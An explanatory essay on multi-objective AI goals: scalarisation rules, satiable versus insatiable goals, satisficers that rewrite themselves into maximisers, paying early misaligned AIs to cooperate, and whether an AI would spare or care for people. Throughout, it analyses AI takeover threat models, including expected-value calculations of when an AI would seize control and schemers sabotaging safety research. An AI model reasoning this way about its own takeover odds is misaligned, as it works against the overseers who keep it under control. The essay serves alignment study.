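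The most common approach is *scalarisation*, which turns the list of scores into one number. The simplest version, a linear weighted sum, can miss good compromises. Suppose an agent has three policies, which score (10, 0), (4, 4) and (0, 10) on two goals. If the weights add up to 1, the compromise always scores 4 and at least one extreme scores 5 or more, so no weights select the compromise. Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, point out that this happens wherever the Pareto front curves inwards. Chebyshev scalarisation with equal weights does select the compromise, because it minimises the largest shortfall from 10, which is 6 for the compromise and 10 for each extreme.

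Another approach is to set a threshold. *A brief review of the reasons multi-objective RL could be important* describes an agent that must reach a minimum on one goal and then maximises another. In the paperclip example, this would guarantee people the minimum even if their goal had a tiny weight. Choosing the threshold is difficult. *LPPG-RL* (2025) traces lexicographic reinforcement learning to Gábor, Kalmár and Szepesvári (1998), and criticises several later methods for needing thresholds that suit the scale of the rewards. Designers must then know a lot about the task in advance and keep adjusting the thresholds.

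Designers can also easily get a strict ranking wrong when they turn it into a single reward. *EvoIdeator* (2026), which uses reinforcement learning to generate scientific ideas, scores each idea against a checklist of nine items, five of which are primary. If an idea meets at least four primary items, its reward counts only the primary items. Otherwise the reward counts all nine, which gives the system more feedback early in training. But if each item is worth one point, an idea that meets three primary items and all four secondary ones earns seven points, while an idea that meets all five primary items earns only five. The reward would then favor the idea that meets fewer primary items, even though it is meant to put those items first. A badly ranked research idea hurts nobody, but the same mistake in a rule meant to rank human safety first would be serious.

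### The case for keeping goals separate

In *Human-aligned artificial intelligence is a multiobjective problem*, Vamplew, Dazeley and colleagues (2018) examined ethical, legal and safety-based frameworks for constraining AI, all of which require an AI to consider several factors that may conflict. *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) takes up the argument and suggests that a separate reward for each aspect of alignment may help where a single reward would be wrong or incomplete.

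A self-driving car, for example, should save time and energy, and avoid harming its passengers, other people, animals and property. Vamplew and Smith's group argue that the engineers who build it are probably not ethicists or lawyers and may not be responsible for its use, so they shouldn't settle the trade-offs alone by fixing a formula that combines these goals. If the car keeps the goals separate, it can show people other than the engineers what each trade-off would involve.

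In the cycle they propose, the AI first works out the best policies for many possible ways of combining its goals. It then selects one and acts on it, and an overseer reviews the result. If the overseer dislikes the trade-off, the AI can switch to another policy without relearning everything. An AI that keeps its goals separate can also notice when it doesn't know which trade-off people want. In one of their examples, a parrot gets loose in an automated factory whose AI has never had to weigh an animal's safety against production. The AI could ask a human, or shut the factory down if nobody answers, though it would have to act at once if the parrot flew into the production line.

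This argument is mainly about oversight, and it is a good one for systems that people can supervise. It is a weaker answer to the worry about a powerful AI that is indifferent to people. Vamplew and colleagues admit that a superintelligent AI might deceive its overseers or reason in ways too complex for them to follow, and that their approach would not guarantee control over it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem also implies that a longer list of rewards does not protect anything left off the list.

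### Is a single number enough?

The 2021 paper was a reply to *Reward is Enough*, in which Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton proposed that maximising a scalar reward, meaning a single number, could account for intelligence and its associated abilities. They acknowledged that an agent may have several objectives, but held that "a scalar reward signal can represent weighted combinations of objectives". They regarded multi-objective learning as a solution to special cases, and expected a solution to the general problem to cover those cases too.

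Vamplew's group argued instead that methods for lists of numbers are more general. A single number is a list with one entry, so a method that handles lists also handles single numbers, but the reverse may not hold. They added that an agent that receives only one number has no basis for adapting when its goals change, whereas an agent that has learned about each goal separately can adapt almost at once.

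They also appealed to biology. An animal has to deal with pain immediately but can put off hunger for hours or days, and its brain values food more when it is hungry. Even if the brain compares all its needs on a single scale, the weight it gives each one keeps changing. Silver and his co-authors could reply that evolution selects only for reproductive success and still produced animals with many drives. Vamplew's group accept that an artificial agent might likewise develop several internal rewards from one external reward, though they think it more practical to design them in. This matters for the argument about indifference because training an AI on a single number then doesn't guarantee that it will have a single goal.

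Much of the mathematical dispute comes from treating "scalar" as if it meant "linear". A sum of logarithms is a single number, and so is the score of the worst-served goal. An AI that maximised either could still give people a share. Reinforcement learning complicates this because the agent normally adds up its rewards step by step. Adding the logarithms of those rewards doesn't give the logarithm of their total, so the agent would have to keep track of running totals, but its reward could still be a single number rather than a list.

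A strict ranking is different, because no single number can represent it in full. Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, explain why by going back to the axioms of expected utility theory. If an agent's preferences between gambles satisfy four conditions, the agent acts as if it were maximising the average of a single number:

- *Completeness*: for any two gambles, it finds one at least as good as the other.
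- *Transitivity*: if it finds *p* at least as good as *q*, and *q* at least as good as *r*, it finds *p* at least as good as *r*.
- *Independence*: mixing the same third gamble into both options, with the same probability, doesn't change which it prefers.
- *Continuity*: if *q* ranks between *p* and *r*, some mixture of *p* and *r* is exactly as good as *q*.

Melvin Hausner proved in 1954 that an agent which satisfies the first three conditions but not continuity acts as if it were maximising a list of numbers in strict order of priority. Shakerinava and his co-authors apply this to safety with an axiom they call Safety First, which describes an outcome so bad that any chance of it, however small, makes a gamble worse than every safe alternative. Continuity then fails, because no mixture of a very good outcome and the disaster is exactly as good as a merely acceptable outcome. The mixture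 is worse if the probability of disaster is above zero, and better if it is zero.

In their example, an agent plans four steps ahead, and moves from certain states carry a 10 per cent chance of disaster. The agent takes the safer route even when the other offers a high reward, and picks the route with more reward when two are equally safe, so it needs separate numbers for safety and reward. Shakerinava and colleagues also found that the best policies under a strict ranking of goals keep many of the convenient properties of policies for a single reward, unlike policies that maximise one goal within limits on others. They list *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) among earlier attempts to base the claim about single rewards on similar axioms.

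Vamplew's group are right that a single number can't express every set of preferences, but this matters little in practice. If an agent has finitely many policies to choose from, a large enough weight on its top goal will produce the same choices as a strict ranking. A strict ranking could also be a bad idea. Almost anything an AI does might change the risk to people very slightly, so a goal ranked below their safety would hardly ever affect its choices. An AI that put people first might spend all its resources on removing the last trace of danger to them, and perhaps forbid them to do anything risky. The split in the table, a billionth of resources for people and the rest for paperclips, holds only if the AI can meet people's needs with certainty.

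The two sides also interpret the same thought experiment in opposite ways. Silver and his co-authors imagined an agent that gets one point for every round pebble it collects. To collect more, it might learn to navigate to beaches, understand tides, use tools, quarry new pebbles, persuade people to help and build a corporation. They saw this as a promising sign that a simple reward could lead to general intelligence. Vamplew's group saw a paperclip maximiser. Both interpretations can be correct, because the incentive to collect more pebbles would lead the agent both to become more capable and to take whatever could be made into a pebble. Adding a second reward for human safety would change the outcome only if the rule for combining the rewards let the second one affect the agent's choices.

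### Tests of the rules

A rule that works in theory may not work in an agent that has to learn. *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL* (Shah and Jeewa, 2025) compared linear and Chebyshev scalarisation with Pareto Q-learning, which learns many trade-offs at once without weights. In the first task, an agent steers a submarine towards treasure. The more valuable treasures are further away, and the agent loses a point for every step, which creates ten optimal trade-offs between value and speed. Shah and Jeewa trained the scalarised agents with eleven sets of weights and averaged all the results over ten trials.

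| Method | Optimal trade-offs found, out of ten |
|---|---|
| Linear scalarisation | 2 |
| Chebyshev scalarisation | 3 |
| Pareto Q-learning | 9 |

The linear method found only the two extremes, the nearest treasure and the most valuable one, as the theory predicts. The Chebyshev method was expected to do much better but did only slightly better. Both sometimes found good trade-offs during training and then lost them.

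In the second task, an agent collected three kinds of shapes in four rooms. This time the linear method did better, finding twelve trade-offs from 64 sets of weights, while the Chebyshev method found nine. The two methods also found entirely different sets of solutions. Pareto Q-learning couldn't run because it stores values for every combination of situation and action, and there were too many combinations. So even in a four-room environment, an AI's designers couldn't count on getting the division of resources that their chosen rule implies.

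Neither task involves safety, so the results are weak evidence about which rule would best protect people. Shah and Jeewa note that comparative studies are scarce in this field even for ordinary tasks. Recent work on safety has concentrated on developing particular rules. *LexiSafe* (2026) ranks safety above reward for agents that learn from existing data. *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) combines fixed safety limits with a smoothed version of Chebyshev scalarisation, and aims for an agent that never breaks the limits, even while it is learning. The limits can apply to a single step or to the total harm over many steps. An agent under a total limit could do all the permitted harm in one step, so designers concerned about sudden disasters would also need limits on single steps.

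## Can an AI with many goals be satisfied?

A rule for combining an AI's goals can give people a share of resources only if at least one of those goals concerns them. If none does, people get whatever the AI leaves unused, which could still be plenty if the AI wanted very little.

A goal is *satiable* if a finite amount of resources can meet it in full, and *insatiable* if more resources always help, however little. A utility function is *bounded* if it has a ceiling. An AI can have a bounded utility function and still be insatiable. Suppose its score for *n* paperclips is n/(n + 1). The score rises with every paperclip but never reaches 1. With 999 paperclips, the AI already has 99.9 per cent of that ceiling.

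### One insatiable goal

In *Can the AI be satisfied*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI probably could not be satisfied to the point where it left people alone. People want only enough oxygen to breathe, but their wish to improve the world has no such limit, so they can always use more resources. Similarly, an AI might meet nearly all its strange goals with the output of one nuclear power plant, but if a single goal remained unsatisfied, it would still prefer to spend the rest of the universe on that one. The more varied its goals are, the more likely it is that at least one can never be fully satisfied.

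The claim about combining goals is correct if the AI adds them together. Past some point the satiable goal adds nothing more to the total, but the total can keep rising because the insatiable goal still adds to it. A strict ranking has the same effect even if the satiable goal comes first, because the AI then uses the insatiable goal to choose among the options that fully satisfy the first.

Under the worst-served rule, by contrast, one satiable goal makes the whole AI satiable. If that goal can't score above 1, neither can the lower of the two scores, so the AI has nothing to gain once both reach 1. But the AI would have to follow this rule exactly, because even a tiny bonus for the insatiable goal would make the AI insatiable again.

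An AI with more goals may be more likely to have at least one that is insatiable. If each of thirty goals independently had a 10 per cent chance of being insatiable, there would be a 96 per cent chance that at least one was. At 1 per cent each, the chance would be 26 per cent. But an AI's goals all come from the same training, so they probably aren't independent. Training that made one goal satiable might make them all satiable, and the number of goals would then matter much less.

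Even if one goal never satiates, we know only that the AI would prefer to have more, not what it would risk to get more.

### Making sure that a car is red

Yudkowsky and Soares describe two more reasons an AI might keep wanting resources. It might never be certain that it had achieved a goal, and so use everything it could get to raise its confidence by tiny amounts. Or it might want to protect something until the end of time, and so build defences against aliens who could turn up millions of years from now. Neither reason requires the AI to have many goals. In their example, a superintelligence that only wants to paint a particular car red could always make extra sure that the car was red, and build defences around it so that nobody could ever paint it blue.

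But the gains from extra certainty can be very small. Suppose the AI is 99.9999 per cent likely to have its red car. Seizing the world's resources can add at most one in a million to that probability. If the attempt fails, people will switch the AI off and repaint the car, so the AI should try only if the chance of failure is below about one in a million. If that chance were one in a thousand, the expected loss would be about a thousand times the largest possible gain.

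The argument from certainty therefore holds only if the AI can seize control at almost no risk. That might be true of the superintelligence Yudkowsky and Soares are writing about, but it is much less plausible for an AI that people could still stop.

People might be one reason the AI doubts that the car will stay the colour it wants. If there is a 1 per cent chance that someone will repaint the car or shut the AI down, seizing control could raise the AI's chance of success by up to 1 percentage point, and it will accept a correspondingly larger risk to do so. It could also buy a padlock, which would provoke nobody and leave it less to gain from drastic measures.

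An AI has more reason to seize resources if it wants to protect something for ever, because small risks add up. If the car has a one-in-a-million chance of being repainted each year, it has only a 37 per cent chance of staying red for a million years. An AI that wanted it to stay red that long could gain a lot from taking over the world, even if the attempt was quite dangerous.

A goal that discounts the future avoids most of this. *We should probably install cheaply satisfied preferences within AIs* suggests making an AI want a tungsten cube to stay on a particular desk, with a discount rate of 21 per cent a year, so that half the value falls within the first three years. If someone had a one-in-a-million chance each year of removing the cube for good, the AI would expect to lose only about four millionths of the total value, and aliens a million years away would count for practically nothing.

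### What a satisfied AI could do to the Earth

An AI whose goals can be fully satisfied could still ruin the Earth while pursuing them. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that such an AI may not be easy to satisfy, and might stop only after it had used several solar systems. It would have to start from Earth, and its most straightforward way of reaching other solar systems could be to strip the Earth of resources until nobody could live on it. The AI might be able to get the same result more carefully, but if nothing it wants depends on people, it has no reason to take that care. It would also still face the danger that people might build a rival.

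The more resources an AI needed, the more harm it would do by accident. Mining enough material to reach other stars might well destroy the Earth, but running one nuclear power plant wouldn't. An AI with such modest needs would be dangerous mainly if it expected people to interfere.

A satisfied AI also gives up nothing by sparing people once it has finished, whereas an insatiable AI always gives up a little. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, Yudkowsky compares asking an AI that is collecting all the sun's light to leave a gap for the Earth with asking the billionaire Bernard Arnault for $77 of his $170 billion. Arnault doesn't hand it over. The analogy is a fair reply to anyone who thinks an AI that wants more would spare people because it would give up so little, but it doesn't apply to an AI that has no use for more light.

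Yudkowsky and Soares also compare people to chimpanzees. Both species of chimpanzee are endangered, although many humans try to protect them and the damage doesn't come from malice. Humans want land and wood, and they can take the chimpanzees' land while keeping their own. The comparison fits an insatiable AI, which could use the Earth as well as the rest of the solar system. It fits a satisfied AI less well, because the humans who clear forests still want more. Chimpanzees also have some human defenders, while nothing in an AI with no goal about people would defend humans.

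### Agents that stop at good enough

Designers could try to build an AI that stops when it has done enough. The economist Herbert Simon called this *satisficing*. *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* (2026) describes it as behaviour organised around an aspiration level instead of an optimum.

The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong explained a problem with satisficing in *Satisficers want to become maximisers*. His satisficer counts paperclips and is satisfied once it expects nine on average, so it can stop when it is 90 per cent sure that it has made ten. A maximiser with a bounded utility function might keep recounting them. But if the satisficer can rewrite itself, becoming a maximiser may be the easiest way to reach its target. A maximiser picks whatever gives the most paperclips on average, so it never expects fewer than a satisficer would in the same position.

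A commenter on Armstrong's post gave an example in which a satisficer can reach its target only by becoming a maximiser. Sally wants an average of nine paperclips and goes on a game show. If she loses a coin toss, she gets eight. If she wins, the host offers her nine, and then ten if she turns down the nine. As a satisficer she would accept the nine, so before the toss she expects only 8.5. As a maximiser she would hold out for ten, so she would expect nine, which meets her target.

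The title of Armstrong's post is too strong, though. As another commenter objected, a satisficer that already expects to reach its target doesn't need to rewrite itself. But nothing stops it from doing so, because it accepts any option above its target, including options that create a maximiser. It would even accept a 10⁻¹⁰⁰ chance of 10¹⁰¹ paperclips, because the expected number is ten. Designers can rule out that gamble by giving paperclips no value after the ninth, but then they have a maximiser with a bounded utility function, which would keep acting to make sure that it has nine paperclips.

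In *Can we just make it lazy?*, Yudkowsky and Soares also worry that a lazy superintelligence could build a harder-working AI, just as a lazy person might well create a tireless servant if it were easy. *It's Hard to Get Robust Laziness* describes their reasoning about the sum of satisfied and unsatisfied preferences as a simplification of a deeper point. They think that pushing towards an outcome is a simpler and more stable way to plan than pushing only a little and never building anything that would push harder. They present this as a lesson from research so far, but it is a prediction about how AIs will develop and has not been proven.

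An agent that doesn't become a maximiser is possible in principle. *Not all non maximisers become maximisers* describes one, but the agent isn't directly useful for anything. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (2024) offers a more practical design for an agent with several goals. The agent's designers specify an acceptable range of results across all the goals, without adding them into a single score. The agent aims for an average result within that range, and uses performance and safety criteria to choose how to achieve it. It therefore has a reason to reject some options that Armstrong's satisficer would accept, provided that the safety criteria cover them.

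The targets must also be attainable. *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* found that, under one simple learning rule, the agent never settles down if its target is too high. An AI with thirty targets, one of them unattainable, could behave much like an AI with an insatiable goal.

### Paying AIs whose goals are cheap to meet

People might also be able to pay a misaligned AI to cooperate. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* (2025) proposes this for AIs with at most a 1 per cent chance of gaining significant control of the future. (Redwood Research studies how to use AIs safely when they may be misaligned.) The AI would reveal its misalignment, stop sabotaging safety research and report any security holes it knew about. In return, its developer would donate to a foundation that promoted the AI's interests. Even an AI with an insatiable goal might agree, because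 a small share of the future can be worth more to it than a very small chance of getting all of it.

Stronger AIs would demand more. In Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), the philosophers Thornley and MacAskill consider an AI with a 50 per cent chance of taking over the universe. If its utility is proportional to its resources, people would have to offer it more than half the universe. They therefore suggest training AIs to be *risk-averse* in resources, which means giving them diminishing returns. Their main example is the utility function

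u(w) = 1 − e^(−0.01w),

where *w* is the AI's wealth in dollars. Utility can't exceed 1, so a takeover with a 50 per cent chance of success is worth at most 0.5. Suppose the AI believes there is a 51 per cent chance that people will keep a promise to pay it *x* dollars. It prefers the promise if 0.51(1 − e^(−0.01x)) is more than 0.5, which takes only about $394, or roughly ten cents a day if the AI discounts future payments at 10 per cent a year.

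This AI is insatiable because another dollar always increases its utility. It is still cheap to pay because its utility is bounded and a small amount of money brings it close to the maximum. If its utility leveled off 10,000 times more slowly, the price would be about $3.94 million, or $1,000 a day, which could still be worth paying for a superintelligence's work.

The deal works only if the AI thinks that payment is more likely than a successful takeover. If it put its chance of success at 99.9 per cent and its chance of payment at 99 per cent, no sum would be enough. So payment fails with the AIs on which the red-car argument depends, those that could seize the world at almost no risk. Thornley and MacAskill accept this limit. They hope to make deals with earlier AIs that are less sure of success, and to use those AIs' help to make later ones safe.

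Other goals could also lead the AI to reject the deal. Suppose it wants paperclips as well as money, and a universe full of paperclips would add *v* to its utility. A takeover is now worth 0.5(1 + *v*). Cooperation is still worth no more than about 0.51, so the AI will prefer to cooperate only if *v* is less than 0.02. If it were 90 per cent sure of being paid, it would still cooperate with *v* at almost 0.8. An AI with one insatiable goal will therefore always want more, but it may still choose not to rebel.

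Thornley and MacAskill advise against paying AIs in points for a similar reason. An AI might learn to be cautious about points and still take huge risks to make paperclips. They would instead train it on choices between real amounts of money or computing power, which are useful for almost any goal. They conjecture that this would lead the AI to adopt final goals that fit with being cautious about resources.

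Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* (2026) recommends giving AIs almost anything cheap that they want, as long as they aren't caught undermining their developers' control. An AI that wants a high score on each task, for instance, would cost very little to satisfy. The developers would look for a reward that the AI liked as much as a 99 per cent chance of the best cheap thing on offer. If all its unintended goals were cheap to satisfy, the AI would have reason to attempt a takeover only if its chance of success exceeded 0.99 times its confidence in receiving the reward. At 90 per cent confidence, that threshold is about 89 per cent.

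One risk, according to the same proposal, is that satisfying the AI's goals that need few resources could leave a more ambitious goal to determine its choices. If the easily satisfied goals had 90 per cent of the weight and the ambitious goal had 10 per cent, the AI would then choose between safe options almost entirely by the ambitious goal. But it would still have a lot to lose from a failed takeover. If a successful takeover is worth 1 to the AI, a failed one is worth 0, and cooperating already gives it 0.9, it should attempt a takeover only if the chance of success is above 90 per cent. If it got nothing by cooperating, any chance of success would be enough.

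Developers would first have to find out what an AI wants. The proposal reports two trials of its procedure on Claude Opus 4.6, a model from the AI company Anthropic. The model generally denied having preferences of its own. It reluctantly chose a donation to charity in one trial and refused both options in the other. It may have had no easily satisfied goals to reveal, or it may have judged that revealing them was unwelcome. Redwood Research's *Fail safe(r) at alignment by channeling reward-hacking into a "spillway" motivation* suggests deliberately giving an AI a goal that is easy to satisfy. Faulty rewards during training might then strengthen that goal instead of a more dangerous one, and developers could satisfy it when they deploy the AI.

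The AI must also believe that people will keep their side of a deal. Its developers control most of what it sees, so it has good reason to be suspicious. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* recommends focusing on deals that both sides can complete and check soon, because these don't depend on long-term promises.

*Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) measured how much of a gamble's average value a model would give up to avoid the risk. For Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5, this rose from about 5 per cent at the lowest stakes to roughly 15 per cent at $10 million. Two smaller models were close to risk-neutral at all stakes. Even the more cautious models were far less risk-averse than Thornley and MacAskill's AIs. The one that costs $3.94 million to pay would accept about $700,000 in place of a 50 per cent chance of $10 million.

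Training can increase this caution. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) found that training could make models of 9 to 31 billion parameters risk-averse in situations unlike those they were trained on, but left open whether their preferences were coherent enough for payment to secure their cooperation. Developers can test such models with increasingly large sums, but they can't safely test them with a real chance to take over the world.

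## Would one of many goals be care for people, and of the right kind?

People may be unable to satisfy a powerful AI or to offer it enough to cooperate. It might still spare them if one of its goals were to care for them, and an AI with many goals has more chances to have such a goal than an AI with one. How much this helps people depends on how often training produces goals about people, and on whether people would find the results acceptable.

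### More goals, more chances

In an online exchange in 2022, several writers on AI safety argued about an imaginary AI whose only goal is to make as many granite spheres as possible. A critic of such examples thought an AI with many objectives would be far safer, because it would probably care about people or other agents to some degree. Another writer added that, other things being equal, the more interests are represented in a bargain, the more likely some are to match ours. Developers should also find it easier to get part of an AI's motivation right than all of it.

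Others replied that the argument for catastrophe works just as well for an AI with 1,000 goals, if all of them are as alien as making granite spheres. People would still be in danger if the AI pursued its goals inconsistently, for example if it had every human bias, or if it worked on granite spheres for only one second in five and spent the rest of its time avoiding shutdown. Even an AI with a goal about people might give them such a small share of the universe that they lost most of what the future could have held. The goal might also have to be right in detail, because an AI could care about people in ways that produced a dystopia.

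The optimists agree that an AI with 1,000 alien goals would be dangerous, but they doubt that all 1,000 would be alien. If each goal had an independent 0.1 per cent chance of concerning people, the chance that at least one did would be about 63 per cent (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). For an AI with a single goal, it would be 0.1 per cent.

But a goal can concern people without being good for them. An AI might want people to be docile or to look happy. Suppose that only a tenth of the goals that concern people are *benign*, meaning that people would welcome what the AI did to achieve them. Each goal then has a 0.01 per cent chance of being benign and a 0.09 per cent chance of concerning people without being benign.

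| Number of goals | At least one about people | At least one benign | At least one unwelcome | Benign only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.5% | 1.0% | 8.6% | 0.9% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 9.5% | 59% | 3.9% |
| 10,000 | 99.995% | 63% | 99.99% | 0.008% |

An AI with more goals is more likely to have a benign one, but its chance of having an unwelcome one rises much faster. With 10,000 goals, it would have one benign goal and nine unwelcome ones on average. The chance that it has a benign goal and no unwelcome ones is at most 3.9 per cent, however many goals it has.

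An unwelcome goal doesn't automatically cancel a benign one. Which of them shapes people's lives depends on how much weight the AI gives each goal and how it combines them, and it might satisfy both in different places. Still, an AI with unwelcome goals could be worse for people than an indifferent one, because it could have a reason to keep them alive in conditions they would hate. If an AI can have a tiny preference for helping the weak, it can also have a tiny preference for watching its enemies suffer or for having arbitrary power over others.

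### Why the goals are not independent

As with satiable goals, the assumption of independence is doubtful, because the goals share a training process. Suppose one training process in ten gives each goal a 1 per cent chance of concerning people, while the other nine never produce such goals. The average chance per goal is still 0.1 per cent. But an AI with 1,000 goals from the first process almost certainly has at least one about people, and an AI from any of the others has none, so the overall chance is about 10 per cent, instead of the 63 per cent it would be if the goals were independent.

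Goals from the same training could also share their mistakes. If an AI learned a wrong idea of what a person is, or of what it means for someone to do well, every goal that used the idea would have the same error, however many such goals there were.

The 0.1 per cent is only an illustration, and the real figure could be far higher. Present AI systems learn from text that people wrote, and developers then reward them for helping people, so their goals are more likely to involve people than randomly chosen goals would be. This makes complete indifference less likely than the arithmetic implies. But the resulting goals may not be benign, since the same training could also give an AI odd preferences about people.

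The 2022 critic also expected AIs to develop something like morality because cooperation would benefit them. This is a weak reason for optimism. Cooperation is beneficial when the other side can punish cheating, and people could punish a superintelligence about as well as animals can punish people. The writer who made this objection later dropped the comparison with animals and gave a better reason for hope. Developers can reward an AI's good behaviour and change its workings directly, so they might get it to care about people without having to bargain with it.

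### The price of sparing people

Even slight care might be enough, because people need very little, and under some ways of combining an AI's goals, a goal with a small weight can still secure a share of resources. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, Yudkowsky calculates that the Earth intercepts about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's output. An AI that surrounded the Sun with collectors would give up that fraction of the energy by leaving a gap for the Earth.

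Yudkowsky's comparison with asking Bernard Arnault for $77 uses the same fraction. He meant it to support only the narrow point that the size of the Solar System doesn't protect people from an AI with no interest in them.

The same figure supports the optimists' case if the AI does want people to live. Yudkowsky himself says that a human body runs on 100 watts, so eight billion people need about 800 gigawatts. That is roughly five millionths of the sunlight that reaches the Earth, before counting the losses in growing food. If developers could make an AI care about people, it wouldn't need the resources of a large Solar System to keep them alive.

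He also explains why random generosity wouldn't help. Arnault could give away $77 about 2.2 billion times before he ran out of money, and there are far more than 2.2 billion things he could spend it on. An AI that scattered its resources over billions of arbitrary projects would probably never spend any on the survival of humanity. This is right about arbitrary projects, but less persuasive about an AI whose training was full of people, since their survival would be a much more likely project than one picked at random.

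An AI that kept the Earth habitable would probably lose more from the delay than from the sunlight it gave up. The quickest way to build vast industry could wreck the climate, so the AI would have to go more slowly. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano guessed that this would set it back by about a month. Ryan Greenblatt, in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), puts the delay from keeping people alive at probably under a month and very likely under a year. He expects the loss to be well under a billionth of the resources that AIs could eventually reach. Keeping people in shelters while the oceans boiled would take fewer resources than preserving the Earth, and keeping them only as digital copies might take about a trillionth.

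An impatient AI would lose much more if it delayed its plans in order to spare people. If it discounted the future at 21 per cent a year, like the AI that wanted a tungsten cube to stay on a desk, it would lose about 2 per cent of the value of its plans by waiting a month. Slight care for people would not be enough to make it accept that loss. Greenblatt points out that impatience also makes an AI less interested in taking over and more willing to accept a deal, so the AIs that would lose the most by sparing people may be less likely to gain power.

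People kept alive by an AI might build a rival to it, but preventing this need not take many more resources than keeping them alive. An AI that already had complete control could assign several superintelligent guards to each person, using little energy compared with what human bodies use. A weaker AI might not have the resources to do this.

### Christiano's case for slight care

If sparing people would take between a billionth and a trillionth of an AI's resources, the AI would have to care very little about them to kill them for that amount. Christiano argued in 2023 that nobody can be confident an AI would care that little. The attitude he had in mind, which he called kindness for lack of a better word, is caring at least slightly that whatever weak agents exist get what they want.

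Humans have some of the right kind of care for weaker creatures. They kill cows for food, but many also care whether the cows get what the cows want, which is different from liking a landscape with cows in it. Christiano thought humanity would spend well over a millionth of its resources on the preferences of weak creatures. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and people spend more than that on respecting gods they don't believe in. So, by Christiano's estimate, anyone who expects an AI to devote less than a trillionth of its resources to kindness expects it to be at least a million times less kind than the only highly intelligent species we know.

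Christiano also thought that a messy set of preferences makes some kindness more likely. If an AI's preferences had a trillion separate parts, one kind part would be enough to give kindness a trillionth of the weight. This is the same arithmetic as with the 1,000 goals, on a larger scale, and he recognised that the argument is stronger when the parts are less correlated.

One objection is that people ask whether AI will be kind only because they happen to be kind themselves, like a marksman who paints the target around his bullet hole. Christiano answered that every species that builds powerful AI would wonder whether the AI will be kind to it. A species that loved art might be foolish to expect its AI to love art, but it would ask about kindness even if it weren't kind itself.

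Yudkowsky argued that human kindness depended on a long series of accidents. Our ancestors had to trade favours, couldn't keep exact track of who was related to whom, and understood other people by imagining themselves in their place. Later they acquired religions that taught them to be good. As Christiano understood him, Yudkowsky gave evolved aliens perhaps a 5 per cent chance of being kind, and AIs trained by current methods almost none.

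Christiano thought the list supported the opposite conclusion. If ten separate causes each made humans a little kinder, kindness doesn't depend on a single fluke, and other minds will have their own causes of kindness. The total effect of many independent causes varies less from one kind of mind to another. For an AI, the causes could include being rewarded for treating people well and learning to imitate people who are often kind.

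He did find one opposing argument persuasive. Natural selection made humans kind when they weren't intelligent enough to notice when kindness didn't benefit them, and it has had little time to act on them since they became more intelligent. Developers keep training an AI as it becomes more capable, so training could remove from the AI a kindness that survived in humans. But this would happen only if kindness made the AI do worse in training, and a very slight kindness might rarely affect its performance.

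A single species is weak evidence, but it is an observation, whereas the claim that kindness must be rare among possible minds depends on counting goals without knowing how training selects them. Such counts are as unreliable here as they are for instrumental convergence. Christiano's argument therefore makes it hard to defend near-certainty that an AI would not care about people at all, but it gives much less support to the idea that an AI would care in a way we would like.

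### Is there one way to be kind?

Soares's main reply was that the kindness Christiano described could be any of several attitudes. An AI could satisfy the preferences people state, those they reveal in their choices, or those they would have if they were wiser and better informed. An AI that wanted to satisfy a baby's preferences would also have to decide whether to let the baby grow up. A superintelligence could work out which answer people would endorse, but it would act on that answer only if it cared about what people would endorse.

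Soares also doubted that humans are an example of the right kind of care, since their concern for the weak comes mixed with a wish to improve them. If we met a young alien civilisation, he thought, we would be more likely to teach it the meaning of friendship than to fulfil its desires as they were. He might pay $5 to satisfy the preferences of every fish, but not if he could use the same $5 to satisfy them in a way that led the fish to become creatures who understood friendship.

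His best point is that an AI may not preserve something, even if doing so takes few resources, if it would rather use those resources for something very similar. Suppose an AI sets aside a billionth of its resources for creatures like us. It values people as they are at 1 point per unit of resources and a more docile version at 1.01 points. If value is proportional to resources, the AI uses the entire billionth for docile people. The weight on the goal ensures that the AI sets aside the billionth but doesn't affect how the AI uses it. An AI could therefore strongly prefer to have something like us around and still change us because it slightly prefers a different version.

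Christiano replied that ordinary kindness doesn't work this way. If you try to help some creatures and they hate it, you stop and try something else. This takes some respect for their wishes and independence, not a complete theory of what they would want after ideal reflection. He thought only an unusual kind of moral theorist would help people in a way they considered as bad as murder.

Soares answered that the creatures might welcome every step and still end up somewhere they would have rejected at the start, just as a teenager with a foolish philosophy might commit to it for life if given the power. Another participant pointed out that a helper worried about this can leave the creatures alone and give them no new powers. For an AI that wanted to do right by people, this option would take few resources and be fairly safe.

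Another objection is that an AI might not favour the people who happen to exist. After reflection, it might decide to be kind to all possible minds and use its resources for those it found most appealing. An AI that had learned from human text might prefer some idealised writer of text to any actual person. This would still be a kind of benevolence, but it wouldn't protect anyone now alive.

The exchange changed Soares's view a little. He came to think there was at least a one-in-a-thousand chance that a misaligned AI would keep people alive and warp them in a direction it preferred, instead of killing them. The remaining disagreement was about how natural it is for a mind to care about what particular creatures want by their own standards. Christiano's analogy with humans is useful if this kind of care is a simple attitude that many kinds of training could produce. But if it is one of countless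 similar attitudes, an AI could easily acquire another of them instead.

### A small weight or a distorted goal

Soares and Yudkowsky develop this reply in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, another part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They distinguish an AI that has all human values at a low weight from one that has only a distorted part of them. They expect partial success in training to produce the second kind, whereas people who hope for a small but pleasant share of the future usually have the first in mind.

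Let *V* be how well people fare by their own standards, *D* an AI's distorted measure of how well they fare, and *X* the value of everything else the AI wants. Suppose one AI maximises *X* + *wV* and another maximises *X* + *wD*, where *w* is the weight on people. With a lower *w*, the first AI devotes fewer resources to people but still uses them to help people by their own standards. The second AI may treat people no better even if *w* is raised, because it becomes more willing to give up its other goals in order to change people in ways that increase *D*.

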